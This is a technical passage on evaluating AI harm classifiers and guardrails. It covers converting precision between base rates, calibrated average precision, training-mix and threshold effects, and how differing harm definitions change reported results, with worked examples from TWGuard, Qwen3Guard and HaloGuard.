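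Another option is to treat both classes as equally common, as Opitz (2024) does in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. This makes scores comparable across datasets and requires no estimate of real traffic. But it is a poor way to choose a classifier for rare harm, because it gives false alarms far too little weight. Siblini and colleagues compared how different metrics ranked 30 models on each of 614 datasets. On the four datasets with less than 1% positives, precision-based metrics converted to a base rate of 50% ranked the models more like AUROC than like the original metrics. This is a small sample, but the formula for F1 also predicts this result.

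Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also favored a low rate when they used F1 at a chosen reference base rate to match language models' internal features to topics in online forum posts. They found that 50% worked badly and settled on 0.1% by trial and error. Their explanation is that a low rate penalizes false positives more, and so favors features that respond only to clear examples of a topic. The evidence is mixed, since ordinary F1 also did well in a later run, perhaps because they had raised the minimum number of positives per topic from 20 to 50.

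When the real base rate is unknown, reporting precision across a range of plausible rates is better than guessing one. Brabec and colleagues plot precision against the base rate on a logarithmic scale, using a hypothetical classifier with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. By the formula, its precision is 98.5% at a base rate of 10%, 85.8% at 1%, 37.5% at 0.1% and 5.7% at 0.01%. If a team knows only that between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 texts are harmful, the classifier's flags could be mostly correct or mostly false alarms.

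At very low base rates, false alarms per correct flag are easier to compare than precision, because differences in precision look trivial. At a base rate of 0.05%, A's precision is 0.8%, and B's is 2.0% if its false-positive rate is 2%. Reviewers would have to read 125 false alarms for every harmful text that A finds and 50 for every one that B finds.

### Calibrated average precision

Average precision combines many thresholds, so a single published value cannot be converted to another base rate. The conversion requires the score and label of every text, or at least the whole precision-recall curve. For teams that have the scores, Siblini and colleagues define a calibrated version, which works in four steps:

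1. Compute the weight w = b/(1 − b) × (1 − b₀)/b₀, where b is the test set's base rate and b₀ is the reference rate.
2. Sort the texts from the highest score to the lowest.
3. At each threshold, count the true positives (TP) and false positives (FP), and compute calibrated precision as TP/(TP + w × FP).
4. Multiply each calibrated precision by the gain in recall at that threshold, and add up the results.

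Suppose an invented test set has four positives and six negatives, a base rate of 40%, and the reference rate is 10%. Each false positive then gets a weight of 4/6 × 9 = 6. Classifier X ranks the texts + + − − − + + − − −, and classifier Y ranks them + − + + + − − − − −. Recall rises by a quarter at each positive, so average precision is the mean of the precision values at the four positives.

| Positive reached | X at 40% | X at 10% | Y at 40% | Y at 10% |
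|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 3rd | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 4th | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Average precision | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Y has higher average precision than X at a base rate of 40% but lower at 10%. Y ranks a harmless text second, which lowers its average precision only a little when harmless texts are fairly scarce but a lot when they are common. A change in base rate can therefore reverse the order of two classifiers by average precision, as it can by F1. Brabec and colleagues show the same reversal between base rates of 10% and 0.1%. It can happen only if the two ROC curves cross, because a classifier whose curve is higher everywhere has the higher average precision at every base rate.

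The weighting has the same effect as copying each negative w times. Baygin and colleagues took 100 positives and 100 negatives and repeated each negative 99 times, which lowered the base rate from 50% to 1% and average precision from 0.884 to 0.354. Calibrating the original 200 scores to a 1% base rate also gives 0.354, without a larger test set.

Abbasi and colleagues used this measure to evaluate their classifiers for detecting hijacked agents, on a test set in which about half the examples were attacks. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had a calibrated average precision of 0.523 at a reference base rate of 10%, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%. A neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls had values of 0.699, 0.382 and 0.265. The network scored higher at all three rates, so the choice of reference rate did not affect the ranking here.

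### Normalized precision

Researchers in image recognition met the same problem when they compared categories within one test. Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012), in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, studied programs that find objects in photographs. Their test images contained 4,528 people and 244 cows, so a program that found both equally well, with equally many false positives, would have had a much higher precision for people. They replaced the number of positives in each category with a constant, N:

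normalized precision = R × N / (R × N + number of false positives)

The correction set N to 742.8, roughly the average number of objects per category. Before the correction, one program's average precision was 0.410 for people and 0.214 for cows. Afterward, it was 0.214 for people and 0.311 for cows, so people had seemed easier to find only because there were more of them.

The formula uses the raw number of false positives, which works when every category is tested on the same images but not when one harm classifier has been run on 1,000 harmless texts and another on 10,000. In *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues adapted the idea to programs that decide whether a photograph contains a given kind of object. They multiply the false-positive rate by the average number of negatives per category, which makes normalized precision the same as ordinary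 precision at a shared reference base rate. When they ranked 20 categories by the best result for each, this correction moved the category for people from 2nd place to 13th.

Separate precision figures for hate, self-harm and crime from the same guardrail need the same correction. Without it, a category may have the highest precision only because it is the most common one in the test set.

### Reweighting and subsampling

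Evaluators can also reach the target base rate by subsampling, which means randomly discarding positives to lower the rate or negatives to raise it. Reweighting, as in calibrated average precision, instead keeps every text and changes how much each one counts.

Subsampling and the formula estimate the same number. Siblini and colleagues compared them on credit card transactions, 0.17% of which were fraudulent, and the average over 1,000 random subsamples came very close to the result of their formula. A single subsample can be far off, however, because it may drop the hardest or easiest texts.

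Brabec and colleagues measured how far off subsampling can be, using a set of photographs in which 0.1% showed an agama, a kind of lizard. To raise the base rate to 1%, they created 30 subsamples, each time randomly discarding about nine in ten of the photographs without an agama. The precision-recall curves differed considerably between subsamples, even though each contained 5,000 photographs. Reweighting the full set gave one curve based on all the data.

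Discarding positives wastes even more data when harm is rare. In an earlier version of their study, Abbasi and colleagues subsampled the attacks to reach each target base rate. Their test set had 831 attacks and 825 harmless sessions, so they could keep only about 17 attacks at a base rate of 2%. For the logistic regression, the resulting 95% interval for average precision was 2.46 times as wide as the one from reweighting.

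Expert advice has also shifted toward adjusting results. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018), by two of the researchers behind the agama test, recommends making the test set as similar to real data as possible and using adjusted precision when that is impractical. In 2020, Brabec and colleagues recommended collecting enough texts of both kinds to measure recall and the false-positive rate well, then adjusting the results to the real base rate rather than subsampling to match it.

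Reweighting cannot make up for having too few negatives in the test set. One of the classifiers that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged none of the 825 harmless sessions, so the formula gives it a precision of 100% at every base rate. But its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.4%, so its precision could be as low as 77% at a base rate of 2%. By the odds rule, it could then be as low as 14% at a base rate of 0.1%.

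### A test on real data

The September 2026 study *Prevalence Determines Precision* shows how much the conversion can matter. It ran one detector on three pools of data, searching stock-index prices for sudden moves that might mark an economic announcement, and used official calendars to check which detections were real. In the pool with a base rate of 10.5%, the measured precision was 0.183. Carrying precision over from the other two pools gave an estimate 422% too high, while the formula's estimate was 3.3% too low.

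The researchers derived the false-positive rate from the detector's own rule, not from published precision. Random price movements alone would trigger that rule in 36.1% of cases, and a simulation matched this figure to within 2%. Harm classifiers have no such rule. The calculation also used the recall from the 10.5% pool, which someone comparing published results would not have.

The study's counts allow a stricter test that uses only what a reader would know. In the pool with a base rate of 82%, the detector made 111 correct detections and 11 wrong ones, a precision of 0.910. Converting this precision to a base rate of 10.5% with the odds rule gives 0.206, about 13% above the measured 0.183. The converted figure is less accurate than the researchers' own calculation, but using 0.910 unchanged would have given an estimate almost five times the measured value.

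The 13% error is small given how little data the conversion used. The pool with an 82% base rate had 200 candidates, of which only 36 were negatives, and the 11 wrong detections among them imply a false-positive rate of 31%. In the pool with a 10.5% base rate, which had about 1,400 negatives, the rate was 35%. The pool with a 100% base rate had no negatives, so its perfect precision gave no information about false positives and could not be converted to another base rate.

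The study covers one type of detector and one financial instrument. Ordinary price movements probably resemble one another more than harmless texts from two different sources do, so the errors could well be larger for harm classifiers.

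## Separating the training mix from the threshold

When evaluators convert two results to the same base rate, each classifier keeps the threshold its team chose. Precision and recall at that threshold depend partly on the training mix, which is the share of positives in the training data. Before crediting a training set with better results, evaluators need to check whether it improved how the classifier ranks texts or only changed how many score above the threshold.

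### How the training mix shifts the scores

In the ideal case, a classifier's score is a calibrated probability. Among texts with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% are harmful, as long as the base rate matches the training mix. Bayes' rule splits the odds that a text is harmful into two factors, where b is the training mix:

odds that a text is harmful = b/(1 − b) × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more common such a text is among harmful texts than among harmless ones. It differs from text to text, while b/(1 − b) is the same for all of them. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

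log-odds = ln(b/(1 − b)) + ln(likelihood ratio)

Raising the share of harmful texts in the training mix from 10% to 50% adds 2.2 to the log-odds of every text. This changes how many texts score above 0.5 but not their order, so the ROC curve, AUROC and average precision on any given test set stay the same.

The next table shows how large this effect can be if the log-likelihood ratio is normally distributed in each class, with a mean of 4.5 for harmful texts and −4.5 for harmless ones, and a standard deviation of 3 for both. AUROC is 0.983 in every row.

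| Training mix | Recall at a threshold of 0.5 | False-positive rate | Precision at a base rate of 1% | Threshold at which the 50% version flags the same texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.3% | 6.7% | 12.4% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 77.9% | 1.3% | 38.1% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 48.7% | 0.12% | 80.2% | 0.99 |

The classifier trained on 50% harmful texts would flag exactly the same texts as the one trained on 1% if its team raised the threshold to 0.99. The precision column alone could suggest that training on a realistic mix produces a far better classifier.

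### Correcting scores for a new base rate

To correct a score, add the log-odds of the new base rate and subtract those of the training mix:

corrected log-odds = raw log-odds + ln(b_new/(1 − b_new)) − ln(b_train/(1 − b_train))

If a model is trained on data with a 50% base rate and used where the base rate is 1%, the log-odds of the base rate are 0 in training and −4.6 in use. The correction therefore subtracts 4.6 from the log-odds of each raw score. A raw score of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.6, so its corrected probability is 0.5. A raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.08, and 0.5 becomes 0.01.

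Moving the threshold has the same effect as correcting every score. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the new threshold as r/(r + r′), where r is the ratio of positives to negatives in training and r′ is the ratio in use. With r = 1 and r′ = 1/99, the threshold is again 0.99. At a base rate of 0.1% it rises to 0.999, so teams should save scores as log-odds or with many decimal places.

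A corrected threshold of 0.5 is right only if missing a harmful text is exactly as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the survey's rule for weighting errors lowers the corrected threshold to 1/21, which corresponds to a raw score of 0.83 in this example.

The correction does not fix scores that were already wrong. As *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out, it leaves an error in log-odds the same size, although the error in probability may grow. If a text's raw score should have been 0.95 but was 0.99, its corrected probability is 0.5 when it should be 0.16.

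Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers*, describe their classifier that searches satellite images for a type of ocean wave. They trained it on equal numbers of images with and without these waves, but only about 5% of the images it screens contain one. At a threshold of 0.5, it had a recall of 96.3% and a precision of 19.2% on images that experts had checked, with 26,472 false positives. Raising the threshold to 0.80, without changing the classifier, cut the false positives to 6,193 and raised precision to 46.4%, but lowered recall to 81.8%.

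### What balancing does in practice

Many teams balance their training data because they expect a classifier to learn little from rare positives. They may discard negatives (undersampling), repeat positives (oversampling) or create artificial positives. Research in other fields suggests that much of the apparent benefit comes from changing the threshold. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews studies of SMOTE, which creates artificial positives by blending real ones. It cites experiments with logistic regression in which three balancing methods did not raise AUROC and improved the trade-off between recall and false positives only as much as moving the threshold did. It also cites a study of ten clinical datasets, with more than 600,000 patients, in which resampling did not systematically improve ranking.

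Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found a similar pattern with models built from many decision trees. Averaged over five datasets, undersampling lowered AUROC only from 0.850 to 0.839, so the models ranked examples almost as well as before. But the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies rose from 0.052 to 0.186, making the scores much less reliable as probabilities.

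### Why real classifiers depart from the ideal

The constant shift assumes that a classifier has learned the true likelihood ratios and that changing the training mix has no other effect. These assumptions can fail in several ways.

Undersampling leaves fewer negatives to learn from. In Liu's most unbalanced dataset, which had 70 negatives for every positive, it left about 50 training examples, and the gap between predicted and observed frequencies rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes most of this increase to the shortage of data, since a control model trained on equally few examples had a gap of 0.397. But the control's training data were also balanced, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of having less data from the effect of changing the mix.

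Artificial positives may also differ from real ones. Liu found that the correction worked after undersampling but not after SMOTE, because SMOTE changes what the positives look like as well as how many there are. Harmful texts written by a language model could cause the same problem.

Some teams keep all their data and give positives more weight during training. In the ideal case, a weight of w adds ln(w) to every text's log-odds. According to *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers* (2026), weights lose their effect on models flexible enough to fit the training data regardless of the weights. In Liu's experiments, weighting raised the gap between predicted and observed frequencies only from 0.052 to 0.058. Subtracting ln(w) from such a model's log-odds could overcorrect them.

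Finally, a model with limited capacity cannot fit every region of the data well, and the training mix influences which regions it fits best. The mix therefore affects how the model ranks outputs, and changing the threshold cannot undo this effect.

### The classic study of training mixes

*Learning When Training Data are Costly* (Weiss and Provost, 2003) measured these effects on 26 datasets. Weiss and Provost trained decision trees at each dataset's natural mix and at 12 others, from 2% to 95% positive, always with the same total number of examples. They also corrected each tree for the change in mix. With this correction, if the natural ratio of positives to negatives was 1 to 5 and the training ratio was 1 to 1, a branch had to contain more than five times as many positives as negatives before the tree labeled it positive. For trees trained on balanced data, the correction reduced the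 error rate by 10.6% and raised it on only one dataset.

Even with the correction, the training mix affected the ranking. By AUROC, the balanced mix was among the statistically best options on 19 datasets and the natural mix on 14. On a dataset with 9.9% positives, AUROC was 0.803 with the natural mix and 0.948 with the balanced mix. By error rate, however, the balanced mix was not among the best options on any of the 12 most unbalanced datasets.

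The ROC curves for one dataset show that the best training mix can depend on the threshold. At high recall, a tree trained with 90% positives did much better than one trained on the natural mix, while at low recall a tree trained with 2% positives did fairly well. With few positives, a tree can learn only a few rules for recognizing them with confidence.

These results apply only partly to harm classifiers. The trees were trained from scratch, whereas most guardrails start from a pretrained language model. The mix also seemed to matter less as training sets grew. Because the total number of training examples was fixed, every extra positive replaced a negative. However, teams that build harm classifiers more often have a fixed number of positives and must decide how many negatives to keep.

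Recent work on guardrails has not found one best method either. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) trained five harm classifiers on data with 3.6% positives and tried six ways of handling the imbalance (*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*). They chose oversampling for two classifiers, ordinary training for one, a weighted loss for one, and for one focal loss, which emphasizes difficult examples. They made these choices mainly by validation recall, which can favor a method that simply makes a classifier flag more often.

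### The TWGuard ablation

In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) compared training mixes for a guardrail that screens prompts from users in Taiwan. They started from Llama Guard 3 and trained it on local data in its natural mix, which was 7.18% positive. They then trained two balanced versions, one with augmented data and one without. The augmented data were harmful prompts that a language model had written by altering harmless ones.

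All three versions used the same test set of 665 prompts, 20% of them harmful, which gives 133 positives and 532 negatives. The published rates are enough to recover the counts:

| | Natural mix | Balanced | Balanced, no augmented data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 16,267 | 2,336 | 1,078 |
| Positives in training | 1,168 | 1,168 | 535 |
| Negatives in training | 15,099 | 1,168 | 543 |
| Positives caught, of 133 | 125 | 128 | 130 |
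| False positives, of 532 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Recall | 0.940 | 0.962 | 0.977 |
| Precision | 0.992 | 0.962 | 0.935 |
| F1 | 0.965 | 0.962 | 0.956 |
| AUPRC | 0.970 | 0.950 | 0.952 |
| Precision at a base rate of 1% | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

On the test set, the natural and balanced versions have almost the same F1, and their precision differs by only three points. At a base rate of 1%, their measured recall and false-positive rates imply a precision of 83% for the natural version and 51% for the balanced one. This wider gap arises because the natural version produced one false positive and the balanced version produced five. With one more false positive, the natural version's precision at the 1% base rate would be 72%.

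Chu and colleagues suggest that training on the natural mix may help the model avoid flagging too much. Their results are consistent with that, but a difference in thresholds could produce much the same pattern. The balanced version caught three more harmful prompts and flagged four more harmless ones, and lowering the threshold would also increase both counts.

The difference in AUPRC, 0.970 against 0.950, suggests better ranking because AUPRC does not depend on a threshold, but it is weak evidence with so few prompts. In an otherwise perfect ranking of this test set, placing one harmless prompt above all 133 harmful ones would lower average precision by 0.034, more than the 0.020 gap. Chu and colleagues report that the balanced versions seem to have given a few harmless prompts very high scores.

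The two balanced versions have nearly identical AUPRC, and Chu and colleagues conclude that the augmented data did not substantially change the overall ranking. But converted precision is 51% with the augmented data and 37% without it, so much of that gap may come from the threshold.

### What a fair rerun would change

Balancing the data changed the mix, but it also removed 13,931 negatives, or 92% of them, and probably changed the amount of training. The researchers trained TWGuard for about one pass through the data in batches of 32, which is about 508 updates for the full set. One pass through the balanced set would be only 73 updates.

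A fair rerun could begin with the researchers' existing scores. By the threshold rule, an ideal model trained at 50% needs a threshold of about 0.93 to flag the same texts as one trained at 7.18% with a threshold of 0.5. If the balanced version had about one false positive and caught about 125 harmful prompts at 0.93, the threshold would account for the gap.

If a gap remained, the researchers could train two more versions to separate the mix from the loss of negatives:

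| | All 15,099 negatives | Only 1,168 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Effective mix of 7.18% | Existing natural version | New version, each negative weighted 12.9 times |
| Effective mix of 50% | New version, each positive weighted 12.9 times | Existing balanced version |

Comparing versions within a column would show the effect of the mix, and comparing them within a row would show the effect of discarding negatives. The researchers should train all four versions for the same number of updates, and training each one several times would show how much results vary by chance. They should still set each version's threshold separately, because weights don't always shift scores as they would in the ideal case.

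The rerun also needs more negatives in the test set. The published counts imply that about 1,200 harmless prompts were used for neither training nor testing, so adding them would more than triple the number of negatives without any new labeling.

Pinelo and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on their satellite images, changing the training mix and the variety of negatives separately. They compared precision at 80% recall and a 5% base rate. More varied negatives raised precision by 4.5 points. Moving the mix toward the natural rate lowered it by 2.6 points when the negatives were varied. Their best training set was balanced but drew its negatives from a wide range of images. If the same were true of guardrails, the advantage of TWGuard's natural version would come from its additional negatives, not its mix.

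### When the choice of negatives changes the ranking

Two studies from October 2026 examine what a classifier learns from different training examples when the mix stays the same. Both use activation probes.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, trained classifiers to predict whether a passage contains the answer to a question. In one version, each negative example paired a question with a related passage that did not answer it. In the other, the researchers deleted the passage from each negative example and kept the question. Both versions used the same positive examples, questions and labels. The researchers then calibrated both versions on the same labeled examples, all with their passages intact, so a difference in calibration data could not explain the results.

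The version trained with full passages still ranked new examples better:

| Dataset | Language model | AUROC, passages deleted | AUROC, passages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.923 | 0.947 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Gemma-2-9B | 0.904 | 0.934 |
| RepLiQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| RepLiQA | Gemma-2-9B | 0.978 | 0.992 |

Moving a threshold cannot change AUROC, so the training negatives must have affected the ranking. But in some tests that combined the classifier with the language model's own output, the version with deleted passages did slightly better with a different fitting method or layer. On RepLiQA, a classifier that used only the number of words in the question and passage also did well, so the results on SQuAD 2.0 are more informative.

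A further experiment measured the effects of the threshold and the training negatives separately on a constructed set of factual questions. Its metric was balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of negatives left unflagged. With Qwen, a classifier trained on short negatives scored 63.8% at its original threshold and 89.8% after the researchers reset the threshold using other scenarios. A classifier trained on negatives with irrelevant text added scored 96.9% after the same reset. Resetting the threshold therefore added 26 points, and changing the negatives added another 7. With Gemma, resetting the threshold added 33 points and changing the negatives added only 1.5, a gain that could be due to chance.

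Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained separate probes to detect high-stakes situations, replies harmful to a person, and replies that followed the user's instructions. Each training set had between 10 and 590 synthetic conversations, half positive and half negative.

The high-stakes and harmful-reply probes needed a median of 22 examples to achieve half of the possible improvement, while the instruction probes needed 164. All three needed roughly 7 to 11 examples to learn a single kind of conversation. They differed mainly in how well examples of one kind prepared a probe for the others. When Checkervarty trained probes on one kind and tested them on the rest, AUROC was 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instruction following.

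For harmful replies, cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.06, depending on which language model wrote the examples. For instructions, AUROC fell by as much as 0.21. Discarding most of the negatives may therefore lower AUROC only slightly if the remaining ones cover the same kinds of text, but much more if whole kinds disappear. Teams can check this by sorting their training data into kinds, training on one and testing on the others. The study covers only three concepts, and because its test sets are balanced, they provide little evidence about performance at the very low false-positive rates that rare harm requires.

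### Matching false-positive rates

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, explain that comparing classifiers at their own thresholds is misleading because any classifier catches more harm if it flags more texts. To test whether probes detect harmful prompts better than a language model's own refusals do, they set each probe's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. At that matched false-positive rate, probes that read the model's activity just before it replied caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for refusals.

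The same method works for two classifiers built from different training data:

1. Choose a false-positive rate that reviewers could handle. For a million harmless outputs a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 false alarms.
2. Using harmless validation texts, find the threshold that gives each classifier this rate.
3. Apply both thresholds to the same test set, and check that the false-positive rates are still about equal, since thresholds can fail on new data.
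4. Compare recall.
5. Repeat at a lower and a higher false-positive rate.

If the two classifiers have equal recall at the same false-positive rate, they also have equal precision at every base rate, and any gap at their original thresholds came from where those thresholds were set. If one still has higher recall, it ranks harmful texts better in that part of the ROC curve. If one classifier has higher recall at some false-positive rates and lower recall at others, the curves cross, and the choice depends on how many false alarms the team can accept.

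TWGuard's balanced version caught 128 of the 133 harmful prompts with five false positives, and the natural version caught 125 with one. The comparison would adjust the natural version's threshold to allow five false positives as well, at which point it would catch at least 125. If it caught 128, the two versions would be equally good at that false-positive rate. If it caught more, its training data would have given it the better ranking at that rate, though a difference of one or two prompts could easily be chance. Testing at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would require more harmless prompts, because one false positive among 532 is already a rate of 0.19%.

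## Comparing classifiers trained on different definitions of harm

Comparing two classifiers at matched false-positive rates works only if their teams agree on which texts are harmless, and often they don't. One team may count any insult as harmful while another counts only threats, and each trains and tests its classifier on labels that follow its own definition. The definition determines both the base rate and which flags count as false positives.

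### One set of texts, several base rates

*DEFVERIFY* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) examines six datasets that researchers use to train hate speech classifiers. In one of them, Davidson, annotators labeled 5.8% of the 24,802 tweets as hate speech and another 77.4% as offensive. Counting offensive tweets as harmful too raises the base rate from 5.8% to 83.2%. In the Founta dataset, counting abusive tweets as well as hate speech raises it from 5.0% to 32.2%.

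Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, built a test that varies the definition of harm. Annotators placed each text in one of five severity tiers, from benign to extreme. Half of the texts are benign, and the rest are split equally among the other four tiers. The strictest definition counts everything above benign as harmful, which gives a base rate of 50%. The loosest counts only the top two tiers, which gives a base rate of 25%.

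Qwen3Guard, a guardrail from Alibaba's Qwen team, had a 19.2% lower F1 on prompts under the loosest definition than under the strictest, even though Ding and colleagues reset its threshold for each definition. Part of this drop comes from the lower base rate under the loosest definition. That alone would reduce a classifier's F1 from 87% to 79% if its recall stayed at 85% and its false-positive rate at 10%. The negatives also become harder to classify, since a third of them under the loosest definition are texts that annotators rated as low or moderate risk.

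### Why converting the base rate is not enough

In an invented example, 2,000 of 100,000 chatbot outputs are harmful under a broad definition, and 200 of those are also harmful under a narrow one. A classifier trained on the broad definition flags 1,500 outputs. Of these, 1,400 are harmful under the broad definition, including 190 that are also harmful under the narrow one.

| | Broad labels | Narrow labels |
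|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| Correct flags | 1,400 | 190 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 1,310 |
| Recall | 70% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 0.10% | 1.31% |
| Precision | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Precision at a base rate of 2% | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Converting the narrow result to a 2% base rate closes more than half of the gap in precision, but 0.60 is still far below 0.93. The classifier, its threshold and the outputs are the same in both columns, so the remaining gap must come from the labels. Sorting the outputs into three groups shows how:

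| | Outputs | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful under both definitions | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Harmful only under the broad definition | 1,800 | 1,210 | 67% |
| Harmless under both definitions | 98,000 | 100 | 0.1% |

Under the narrow definition, the 1,800 outputs in the middle row become hard negatives. They make up 1.8% of the negatives but 92% of the false positives. The conversion formula cannot remove this effect. Without those 1,800 outputs, narrow precision at a 2% base rate would be 0.95.

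The classifier's narrow precision of 0.127 is low, but it is close to the maximum possible when flagging 1,500 outputs. Only 200 outputs are narrowly harmful, so even a perfect ranking would have a precision of 0.133. The low precision therefore does not prove that the classifier is bad at finding narrow harm. A stricter threshold might raise precision a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether the narrowly harmful outputs have the highest scores.

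### Early work on abuse detection

Researchers encountered this problem in social media moderation before chatbot guardrails existed. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) trained a classifier on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Annotators had labeled a comment "toxic" if it was rude, hateful or otherwise likely to make someone leave the conversation. The researchers then tested the classifier on tweets that other teams had labeled under four different definitions.

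| Definition | Recall | Precision at a base rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 94% | 19% |
| Hateful | 62% | 14% |
| Racist | 35% | 8% |
| Sexist | 26% | 6% |

The classifier wrongly flagged 4% of normal tweets. The precision column uses that rate for all four definitions, so precision differs between them only because recall does. On the combined test set, the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes averaged 0.90. This average hid the low recall for racist and sexist tweets because 72% of the positives were in the abusive class.

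Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko distinguish a mismatch in definitions from a mismatch in topics. About half of the Wikipedia comments concerned matters such as editing and sources, which rarely come up on Twitter. Removing the harmless comments on these topics from the training data raised recall from 35% to 40% for racist tweets and from 26% to 30% for sexist ones, and slightly lowered the false-positive rate. The mismatch in topics therefore explained a small part of the low recall. The mismatch in definitions may explain much of the rest, although the training data also contained few examples of racism and sexism.

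A dataset's written definition of harm does not reliably predict how a classifier trained on it will behave. Khurana and colleagues broke each dataset's definition into parts, such as which groups can be targets and whether stereotypes count. Classifiers did not do better on another dataset when its definition was similar to their own. They also often failed to follow their own definition. One dataset's definition excluded attacks on dominant groups, but classifiers trained on it still flagged hostile statements about white people. Of the training texts that contained the word "white", 746 were labeled as hate and 394 were not, and many of them expressed white superiority. The classifiers may have learned to associate the word with hate.

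### Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes

Users can change Qwen3Guard's definition of harm without retraining it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes three classes, "safe", "unsafe" and "controversial". The controversial class covers texts whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. Strict mode counts these texts as harmful, and loose mode counts them as harmless.

Few training texts were initially labeled "controversial", the middle class, so the Qwen team added more of these labels automatically. It split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, with different shares of harmful examples so that one model flagged more texts than the other. Each pair then labeled the half it had not been trained on, and any text on which the two models disagreed became "controversial". The middle class therefore consists largely of texts whose label depends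 on the training mix, so switching modes is closer to moving a threshold than to adopting a different written policy.

The better mode depends on the test set. These are the F1 scores of the largest version on prompts:

| Test set | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9% | 82.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Aegis | 91.4% | 76.0% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 86.1% | 82.5% |
| WildGuardMix | 88.9% | 85.6% |
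| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| HarmBench | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| Average | 86.2% | 86.3% |

Part of loose mode's advantage on ToxicChat may come from the dataset's low base rate, which increases the effect of false alarms on F1. The definitions of harm probably matter too. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports a multilingual test in which loose mode led 87.1% to 78.9%.

The Qwen team reports a headline average of 90.0% and discloses that this uses the better mode for each test set. PolyGuard, which has only one mode, averages 87.0%. Qwen3Guard is three points ahead if evaluators pick the mode that best fits each test set's labels, but slightly behind if they use one mode throughout. A team that knows its policy may reasonably choose a mode to match it, but should do so before seeing the test results.

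Chu and colleagues scored both modes on the 665 Taiwanese prompts they used to test TWGuard. Strict mode had the higher F1, but it tripled the false-positive rate to 3.9%, or 21 of the 532 harmless prompts. Eighteen of those 21 involved politics, including a request for a neutral statement about the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. The annotators regarded such prompts as ordinary civic discussion. They labeled a prompt harmful only if a system should block it outright, and left merely sensitive prompts for the chatbot to handle.

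Strict mode's higher F1 is weak evidence about its precision. Its ratio of recall to false-positive rate is at most about 25, even with perfect recall. Loose mode, with about seven false positives, would have a higher ratio if it caught more than a third of the harmful prompts, and would then have higher precision at every base rate.

### Relabeling the errors of HaloGuard

A team can also change the labels without changing its classifier's output. The company Astroware AI did this in *HaloGuard 1.0* (July 2026). Its developers generated training data for HaloGuard, a guardrail for prompts, from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. They tested it on seven public benchmarks and then reviewed 1,420 of its apparent errors against the same constitution.

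They judged 731 of these to be errors in the benchmark labels, 648 to be real mistakes by the classifier and 41 to be unclear. Label errors accounted for 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false positives. Correcting the labels lowered the smaller version's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and its false-positive rate from 4.3% to 3.2%, and raised its F1 from 90.9% to 95.3%.

Some of the original labels look wrong. One benchmark labeled a request for a plan for world domination as harmful, although the prompt was plainly not serious. Another disputed prompt asked for a joke about men, which is harmless under HaloGuard's constitution but could be harmful under a policy against demeaning jokes about any group. *CourtGuard* (2026), which relabeled samples from several benchmarks under its own policy, cautions that a changed label does not mean the original was wrong.

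There are two further reasons to treat the corrected scores with caution. The developers judged their own model by the rules they had used to generate its training data. They also reviewed only the cases in which the model and the benchmark disagreed. If the benchmark wrongly labeled a harmless prompt as harmful and HaloGuard flagged it, the flag still counts as correct. The review could therefore remove errors from the classifier's record but not add any. The developers call their corrected figures conservative because they did not review every error, but to support that claim they would also need to review a random sample of the answers that counted as correct.

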